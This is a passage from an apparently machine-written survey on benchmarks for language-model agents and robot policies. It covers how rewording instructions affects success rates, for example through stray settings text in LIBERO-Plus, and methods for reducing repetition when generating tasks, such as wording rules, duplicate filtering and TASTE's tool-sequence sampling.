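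Li, Tan and colleagues used paraphrases meant to keep every object recognisable. With these, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on LIBERO-Goal fell by 10.4 points, compared with about 33 in LIBERO-Para. A result for "paraphrasing" in general therefore means little unless readers know what kinds of change the paraphrases made.

*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem when ranking six robot systems. On the standard LIBERO tasks, the systems' average success rates were within 1.58 points of each other. On LIBERO-Para, they ranged from 51.2% to 82.2%. Only three of the six evaluations fully met the paper's standard for faithful reproduction, but the success rates in those three still spanned 23.1 points.

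The same systems were also scored on the language test from LIBERO-Plus, another benchmark of altered LIBERO tasks. Cosmos Policy came second on that test with 89.1% but fifth on LIBERO-Para with 70.5%. Six systems are too few to compare rankings precisely, but the example shows that a policy can handle one set of rewordings well and another much less well.

### Stray text in LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* concludes that robot policies are largely insensitive to changes in language. It tests them on 10,030 altered tasks. The alterations cover object layouts, camera angles, the robot's starting position, instructions, lighting, backgrounds and sensor noise.

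Users of LIBERO-Plus had noticed that many of its instructions contained text that didn't belong there. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) found that 8,493 of the instructions, or 84.7%, ended with the benchmark's own settings. A policy might be told to put the alphabet soup in the basket, followed by "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381". In these cases, a test that was supposed to change only the camera or the lighting also changed the instruction.

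The researchers removed the stray text and tested ten policies again on the same scenes. For eight of them, the success rate changed by at most 8.2 points in any group of tasks. The other two were versions of a small model called SmolVLA. One gained 17.7 to 40.8 points, depending on the group. The other, SmolVLA-LP, gained 28.4 to 51.7 points, although it had trained on data from LIBERO-Plus.

Removing the stray text also changed which policy looked better. On the group of tasks about picking up named objects, π0 went from 36.5 points ahead of SmolVLA-LP to 12.4 points behind.

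The extra words lowered success, not the settings themselves. On a sample of 100 of these tasks, SmolVLA-LP completed 10.0% with the stray text and 62.3% without it. Replacing the stray text with the same number of ordinary words brought the rate back down to 11.3%. On the standard version of LIBERO, adding two neutral words to the end of an instruction lowered SmolVLA-LP's success rate by 76 percentage points and the other SmolVLA model's by 31.8.

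Ide and colleagues then gave the policies the instruction for a different task on LIBERO-Goal. Every policy, including both SmolVLA models, completed the new task in 76% to 99% of attempts, and none completed the original task. The SmolVLA models therefore did use their instructions, but adding two neutral words after the correct instruction on the same tasks lowered their success rates by 61.6 and 51.2 percentage points.

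This is strong evidence of dependence on the exact form of a sentence, because the extra words named no object, direction or action. The problem also appears to vary greatly between policies. Six other policies lost at most 4.5 points on average when the researchers added two random ordinary words. Even with 32 extra words, five of the six changed by less than 6 points, while π0.5 lost 16.4.

### Other explanations for a drop

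Apart from memorisation, the simplest explanation for a lower score after rewording is ordinary variation between runs. When Weber and Taneja gave four models the same 42 database questions three times in the same words, the most consistent model, Claude Sonnet 5, produced three identical outputs for only 26 of them. The others did so for 11 to 13. Different queries can give the same correct answer, so comparing outputs overstates how often the result changed. Even so, single attempts at a task and its paraphrase will often differ because of this variation alone.

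Li, Tan and colleagues ran the original instructions twice to estimate how much success rates vary between runs. OpenVLA's success rate on one group of tasks was 85.6% in the first run and 83.6% in the second. With a paraphrase, it was 47.6%, which is 38 points lower than in the first run and far too large a drop to be due to differences between runs.

New wording might also make a policy's movements less steady without changing what it is trying to do. To test this, the researchers sampled four movements at each step for the same paraphrase and used the one closest to the other three, which removes much of the random variation. Success rose from 47.6% to 58.0%, so unsteadiness explains part of the loss. But most of the error was systematic, since success was still 27.6 points below the original result.

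Another possibility is that the paraphrase changes the task. In the same study, a language model had approved all the paraphrases, but one author judged that 78 of the 240 used in the tests (32.5%) changed the task. In ALFWorld-Para, 2.7% of cases were doubtful. The two studies used different paraphrases and judges, so these figures aren't directly comparable, but the 32.5% is a reason not to rely on a language model's approval. When the researchers left out the 78 paraphrases, each estimated loss stayed within its original 95% interval, so altered tasks don't explain the result.

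The best test of narrow training is to vary only the wording of the training instructions. Li, Tan and colleagues trained OpenVLA further on demonstrations it had already seen, with the instructions paraphrased, and trained a control version with the original instructions. Afterwards, the control version scored 32 points lower on paraphrased instructions than on the originals, while the version trained on paraphrases scored 2 points higher.

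The benefit extended to phrasings that were not in the training data, and the policy still depended on its instruction as much as before. Both versions were trained on the same movements, so the difference must come from the wording, which means that narrow wording in training caused most of OpenVLA's loss. A second training run and a test with OpenVLA-OFT gave the same result. There is no equivalent experiment for ALFWorld, where the untrained models' losses suggest a more mixed explanation.

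### Larger models and longer tasks

Rewording doesn't always change scores much. *MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) tests how language models choose between a workplace goal and people's safety. Three models generated the scenarios from planned combinations of industry, type of harm and incentive, and 25 people rated them for harmfulness and realism. Each of the 2,440 scenarios in the main set ends with a choice between two options. The results were consistent when the researchers paraphrased the material.

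The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the strongest available in 2025. Their results are a counterexample to the idea that any paraphrase will disrupt a model. But the model only has to choose between two options it is shown. It doesn't have to search for an object that may have another name, or complete a series of steps in which one early mistake can ruin the rest. The researchers also hadn't trained the models on the scenarios. And an overall score can stay the same while individual answers change in both directions.

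None of the studies described here tests the strongest agents of 2026 on reworded versions of long tasks. The language models in ALFWorld-Para have between 1.5 and 24 billion parameters, and the robot policies are also small by current standards. In ALFWorld-Para, the three prompted models with at least 14 billion parameters lost 21% to 27% of their successes, while the two with 7 or 8 billion lost 43% and 46%. More capable models may handle new wording better, but five models are too few to establish a trend, and the two smaller ones were already less reliable on the original instructions.

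## Methods for reducing overlap

Designers can limit how often a pattern recurs in their own benchmark, though they can't control which patterns an agent has already seen. They can reduce this repetition while a model writes the tasks, when they filter its output, or when they choose the required steps before anyone writes an instruction.

### Wording rules in the prompt

The easiest method is to tell the generator which words and sentence forms to avoid. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, wrote an unusually detailed set of such rules, though not for an agent benchmark. They were studying whether a language model's internal activity shows if a request requires looking something up, computing something, or changing something in the outside world. Each requirement can be present or absent, so there are eight classes of request. If every request for a computation contained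 the word "calculate", a program could identify those requests from that word alone.

GPT-5-mini wrote the requests in blocks of eight, one from each class, set in the same scenario, such as managing a calendar. The prompt allowed each opening verb only once per block, limited if-then sentences to half the block, and suggested replacements for overused words, such as "tally" or "work out". A program assigned each request one of eight sentence forms, including a question, a terse command and a request with the background first. These assignments shifted by one place with each new block, so every class got every form over eight blocks.

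Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed the requests one at a time and then each block as a whole. It accepted 1,635 of the 1,680 requests in the first review, and the two reviews together sent back 52. GPT-5-mini rewrote each of the 52, with the other seven requests in the block as context and an instruction not to copy their templates.

These rules apply only within a block, so "move" could still open one request in each of the 210 blocks. Similarly, the reviewing model in *VeriWeb* could not detect duplicates across batches.

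A rotation can also create a new pattern. Choo and colleagues listed eight kinds of computation, such as sums, rankings and unit conversions. Four classes of request in each block need a computation, and the program moves four places along the list from one block to the next. It returns to its starting point after two blocks, so each class gets only two of the eight kinds. For example, requests that combine a lookup, a computation and an action always involve either a threshold ("if the rate is below 1.08") or a ranking. Moving three or five places each time would have given every class all eight kinds.

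### Asking for several ideas and keeping count

Wording rules do not control which ideas the model chooses, and it tends to return to the most typical ones. Zhang, Yu and colleagues traced this tendency to preference training and proposed verbalized sampling to counter it. The user asks for several answers at once, each with the model's estimate of its probability. A typical reply to that request is a varied list, so a preference for typical replies reduces variety less.

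The earlier example, in which training had changed the probabilities of three equally good ideas to 78%, 20% and 2%, illustrates their explanation. Someone who asks for one idea ten times has only an 18% chance of seeing the rarest, but a single request for a list of three ideas can return all of them.

The model writes the stated probabilities as text rather than measuring them, so they are a rough guide at best. Asking for improbable ideas may also produce tasks that no user would request. Lists from separate calls can overlap, so designers still need to compare tasks across the whole set.

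A program can count what earlier tasks have used and steer the model towards what they have used least. Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Simulate to Generalize*, generated training tasks for agents from 1,062 functions in 65 invented applications. For each new task, their program chose applications with a probability inversely proportional to how often earlier tasks had used them, so an application used in 10 tasks was four times as likely to be chosen as one used in 40. The program then told the model to focus on the functions that earlier tasks had used least.

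This prevents a few popular functions from dominating the set. But the program counts functions one at a time, so it cannot detect whether most tasks use them in the same order.

### Rewording in a separate stage

Designers can also let the generator write in its usual style and change the wording afterwards. Huang, Chen and colleagues did this in *Loyal Agents* (2026) for LoyalAgent-Bench, which tests whether an agent acting for someone protects that person's interests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 10,298 records covering 42 kinds of situation, such as negotiating a rent or choosing an insurance policy. Gemini 3.1 Pro then rewrote the user's request in each record. The researchers chose a model from a different company so that one model's habits would not appear throughout the dataset.

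For each record, Gemini took the role of the user and followed settings for tone, order of information, length and speaker. For example, a request might have to sound anxious, start with the background, be brief and come from someone speaking on the user's behalf. The settings rotated so that each of the four tones appeared in a quarter of each situation's records. Gemini was not allowed to add facts or change any field used in scoring.

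| Measure | Requests about protecting private information (6,700) | Requests about resisting manipulation (3,598) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU (lower means more diverse) | 0.011 | 0.020 |
| Distinct-2 (higher means more diverse) | 0.223 | 0.229 |
| Share with the most common five-word opening | 2.9% | 3.6% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the rewording "effectively eliminates template-level repetition", but they give no scores for the text before rewording. The original text may therefore partly explain the low scores.

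The self-BLEU scores are almost certainly averages of comparisons between pairs of requests. A distinct-2 of 0.223 means that more than three quarters of the two-word runs in the set repeat an earlier one, so comparing each request with all the others at once would give a much higher score than 0.011. Only about 4% of the pairs among the 6,700 requests come from the same kind of situation. If those pairs averaged 0.20 and the rest 0.003, the overall average would still be 0.011. There could therefore be a good deal of repetition within each kind of situation despite the low overall score.

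The opening words are better evidence, because a shared opening is a common sign of a template. About 194 of the 6,700 requests start with the most common opening.

Huang and colleagues split the records at random, so the training and test sets contain the same 42 kinds of situation. They point out that low self-BLEU doesn't imply that an agent will cope with new kinds of situation.

Lee and colleagues reworded some of their generated tasks because they read like lists of steps. A model condensed these into requests that a user might make, and if a language model rejected the new version, the pipeline kept the original. This is a sensible safeguard, but the tasks that are hardest to reword keep the generator's style. The condensed tasks may also be harder, because the agent has to work out the steps for itself.

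New names for objects caused most of the losses in ALFWorld-Para, so changing only the tone and structure of a request may do little to reveal memorised wording. Designers who want to test for memorisation should also replace the nouns with other names that people use.

### Removing duplicates

Duplicate removal can begin with the seed instructions. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used seed instructions from eight existing benchmarks to build a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act. They discarded very short or damaged instructions and removed duplicates at three levels of detail. At one level, they used simplified versions of the text, called fingerprints, to catch instructions that differed only in a file name or timestamp.

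A simple fingerprint would be the text in lower case, with every file name and date replaced by a marker. "Email budget.xlsx to Dana by 4 May" and "Email notes.docx to Dana by 9 June" would then have the same fingerprint. Their ROUGE-L F1 is 0.57, so Self-Instruct's filter would have kept both.

Fingerprints miss paraphrases and can also remove tasks that aren't duplicates. "Book the hall for 30 June" and "Book the hall for 31 June" would have the same fingerprint, although the second date doesn't exist. In a benchmark about when not to act, the second task could be there to test whether an agent notices the invalid date.

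From the remaining instructions, Liu and colleagues selected 100 seeds for each of eight reasons not to act, such as missing information or a failed tool. Their program drew from the eight source benchmarks in turn and prioritised environments with few seeds so far. They also aimed for equal numbers of requests for information and requests for a change. Without such balancing, a large source benchmark could supply most of the seeds and pass on its templates.

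The 800 seeds led to 263 finished pairs of tasks, with 30 to 39 pairs for each reason. GPT-5.4 rewrote the seeds after the duplicate removal, and the later checks mainly tested whether each task was valid. Rewriting could have made different seeds alike, so a second round of duplicate removal would have been useful.

Yin, Pang and colleagues (2024) used embeddings to remove instructions that were close in meaning when building *SafeAgentBench*, a benchmark of 750 tasks for simulated household robots (450 hazardous and 300 safe). Before this step, GPT-4 wrote instructions from lists of objects and actions, then selected those that the robot could carry out. After it, people reviewed all the remaining instructions and the conditions for success.

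Checking whether the tasks worked before removing duplicates makes sense, because the program might otherwise have kept a broken task and discarded its working duplicate. Putting human review last also meant people had fewer tasks to read.

The description of the filter gives no cut-off and no count of removed instructions, so it is hard to tell how strict the filter was. It evidently did not remove tasks with the same steps. Three of the published safe tasks are to place a statue on a shelf, a vase on the floor and a watch on a side table. In all three, the robot picks up an object and puts it down.

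### Choosing the steps before writing the task

Filters can only choose among the tasks that a generator has written. If most of the candidates require the same search, edit and email, even a perfect filter will leave a small set. Keren and colleagues avoided this problem by reversing the usual order of work. Their method, TASTE, first chooses a sequence of tools and then has a model write a task that needs it:

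1. A program builds sequences one tool at a time, and Gemini-3-Flash judges whether a realistic request could require each sequence. The program learns from these judgements over 3,000 rounds.
2. The program draws 2,000 different sequences of up to 15 tools. It sorts them into as many groups as the benchmark needs tasks, using the weighted edit distance described earlier. From each group, it takes the sequence with the smallest total distance to the others.
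3. Gemini-3-Flash invents a customer whose problem requires that sequence, then writes the instruction and the database records.
4. A program checks that the correct solution runs. An agent then attempts the task with hints, which consist of the correct tool calls in shuffled order with some details missing. If the task fails these checks repeatedly, another sequence from the same group takes its place.
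5. Gemini-3-Pro makes the task harder without changing the sequence. The customer may become vague or give wrong information, and the database may gain decoys, such as a fully booked flight on the right route.

In the first step, the probability of each tool depends on the two tools before it:

P(next tool) ∝ (S⁺ / (S⁻)^λ)^T.

S⁺ is the estimated probability that the tool follows those two in accepted sequences, and S⁻ is the same probability for rejected sequences. λ sets how strongly rejections count, and T, which changes over the rounds, controls how closely the program follows these scores. For example, changing a booking straight after cancelling it is common in rejected sequences, so the program learns to avoid it.

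In the airline domain, Gemini judged 6.7% of randomly assembled sequences plausible, compared with 86.7% of those from the trained program. All the reported percentages are multiples of 1/30, which suggests samples of about 30 sequences. If so, the 95% interval for the 86.7% figure runs from about 70% to 95%, and the improvement is far too large to be due to chance.

Keren and colleagues applied TASTE to the three domains of τ²-Bench and report that the new tasks more than double the number of unique tool combinations. They measure this as the share of tool runs that are distinct, averaged over runs of two to six tools. Depending on the domain, this share rose by up to 111% and the average weighted edit distance rose by up to 124%. The edit distance rose partly because the new sequences are longer.

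The 278 new tasks cost $725, or about $2.61 each. AgentSynth's tasks were far cheaper, but six closely related ones came from each chain.

The hint-assisted agent is a useful but imperfect check. Keren and colleagues tested it on τ²-Bench tasks that an earlier audit had left unchanged or substantially corrected. It accepted none of the eight invalid airline tasks. For retail, the published precision of 0.97 and recall of 0.83 imply that it accepted two of the nine invalid tasks. It also rejected a quarter of the valid airline tasks. If those were mostly the harder ones, such a filter would make a benchmark easier. To look for invalid tasks that the check had missed, the researchers examined the 15 new tasks that no agent completed and found all of them valid.

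TASTE spreads tasks across different procedures rather than in proportion to how often customers need them, so a rare procedure can count as much as a common one. This helps find weaknesses but makes the average score a poor predictor of everyday performance. A customer invented to fit a sequence of tools may also make an odd combination of requests.

### Why the scores fell

Gemini-3-Flash did much worse on the new tasks. The customer in these tests is also a language model, and the table shows results with two customer models.

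| Domain | Simulated customer | Original tasks completed | New tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-5.2 | 82% | 56% |
| Airline | Gemini-3-Flash | 72% | 34% |
| Retail | GPT-5.2 | 87% | 55% |
| Retail | Gemini-3-Flash | 88% | 44% |
| Telecom | GPT-5.2 | 94% | 61% |
| Telecom | Gemini-3-Flash | 90% | 55% |

Keren and colleagues summarise this as a fall from 0.82–0.94 to 0.28–0.61, leaving out the airline result that began at 0.72. The 0.28 is from a stricter measure, which requires the agent to succeed on all three attempts at a task, and the original score on that measure was 0.68. On single attempts, the scores that began at 0.82–0.94 fell to 0.44–0.61.

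The last step of TASTE is meant to lower scores, so this fall cannot be credited to diversity alone. That step by itself cut success on the airline and retail tasks by 36% to 55%. The scores in the table fell by 32% to 53% of their original values, so the added difficulty could account for all of these falls. In AppWorld, where agents write code to operate everyday apps, the same kind of added difficulty lowered the success of four agents by 29% to 41%.

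The new tasks also require more steps. When Keren and colleagues split the tasks into a longer and a shorter half, success was 30% lower on the longer half. Success was 43% lower on tasks where more of the tool calls change something.

Comparing the original tasks with the new ones before hardening would not settle the question either, because at that stage the new tasks' instructions spell out what the customer wants step by step and are unusually easy to follow. A better test would use only tasks written by TASTE and compare sequences that already occur in τ²-Bench with new sequences of the same length. If agents did worse on the new sequences, familiarity would be a more likely explanation.

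The fall also varied between agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost between 8 and 13 points, but with one of the simulated customers, DeepSeek-3.1 completed 47% of both the original and the new retail tasks. Agents may differ in how much they depend on familiar sequences, or in how well they deal with vague and mistaken customers.

### What variety costs

Rewording can change a task without anyone noticing. In Choo and colleagues' scheme, "book the first available appointment" is a simple lookup, while "book the earliest appointment" requires a comparison. Their rules discourage frequent use of "first available", and a model could easily replace it with "earliest", so the prompt has to forbid that word in simple lookup requests. The difference can also matter to an agent, because a clinic's website may list appointments by doctor instead of by time.

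People have to check for such changes, because a model's approval isn't enough, as Li, Tan and colleagues found with their paraphrases.

Strict filters remove tasks that are worded alike but differ in an important way. In one of Yin and colleagues' hazardous tasks, the robot slices an apple and puts it in the fridge with the door left open, while in the safe version it closes the door. The two instructions have a ROUGE-L F1 of 0.77, so Self-Instruct's cut-off of 0.7 would reject one of them. Since the benchmark contains both, the embedding filter either was fairly lenient or did not compare hazardous tasks with safe ones.

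Unusual wording can also be unrealistic. ALFWorld-Para calls an egg a "cackleberry", and an agent's failure to recognise that word would not matter to many users. Huang and colleagues had three people check a sample of 168 records, including for whether the requests sounded natural. Between 92% and 94% of the records passed all the checks. However, the reviewers didn't see the original requests, so the audit can't show how often Gemini changed the meaning when it reworded them.

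In some benchmarks, similar wording is necessary. Liu and colleagues' tasks come in pairs that differ in one respect, such as a missing detail or a broken tool. The agent should act in one task and decline or ask a question in the other, and it gets credit only if it does both. An agent that ignored the content and acted with probability q would pass a pair with probability q(1 − q), which is never more than 25%. If the two instructions also differed in tone or sentence structure, the agent might respond differently because of the wording. SafeArena's matched pairs have the same purpose.

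Designers can keep the wording matched within each pair and vary it between pairs. The duplicate filter should then compare only one task from each pair, and the analysis should count each pair as one unit. Liu and colleagues removed duplicates before they created the pairs, so their filter did not compare tasks within a pair.

### A worked procedure

This example uses invented numbers to show how the methods can be used together. A team has 40 seed tasks for an office agent and wants to generate 400 candidate tasks.

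1. Generate ten candidates from each seed, five at a time, and show the model the goals already in the set. Ask for new goals or procedures, not just new names and dates. Record the seed, template, model and prompt for every candidate. Add ten deliberate paraphrases of other candidates, labelled in a separate file, to test the later steps.
2. Filter out candidates that don't work. The starting state must load, a correct solution must pass the check, and an agent that does nothing must fail unless the right response is to do nothing. Suppose 290 of the 400 remain. Then compare fingerprints and look through the matches for contrasts worth keeping. Suppose this leaves 260.
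3. Inspect each task beside its five nearest neighbours, chosen by wording, embedding and sequence of actions. That is 1,300 comparisons, or about 3.6 hours at ten seconds each. Mark each pair as the same task, the same procedure or different, and remove repeated tasks unless they are deliberate pairs. Suppose 220 remain. If most of the planted paraphrases are still there, the team needs a better way of choosing neighbours.
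4. Review every remaining task with two people, who look for unclear instructions, wrong answers and unnatural wording. At the five minutes per task that AFTER's reviewers needed, this takes each person about 18 hours. Suppose 200 tasks pass.
5. Group tasks that share a seed, a template or a procedure. Suppose some seeds turn out to require the same procedure, so there are 36 groups instead of 40. Keep five tasks from each, for a total of 180. Publish 12 groups (60 tasks) for development and hold out the other 24 groups (120 tasks) for testing.
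6. Report how many tasks each step removed, the similarity measures and cut-offs, the closest remaining pairs, and the size of each group. Give success rates with clustered standard errors, and report the development and held-out results separately.

If results within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the 120 held-out tasks provide about as much information as 40 independent ones. At a success rate of 50%, the margin of error would be 15.5 percentage points, compared with 8.9 for 120 independent tasks.

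Generating more variants would barely reduce the margin. With ten tasks in each of the 24 held-out groups, it would fall only to 14.8 points. Spreading the same 240 tasks over 48 groups would reduce it to 11 points, so the team would do better to write more seeds.
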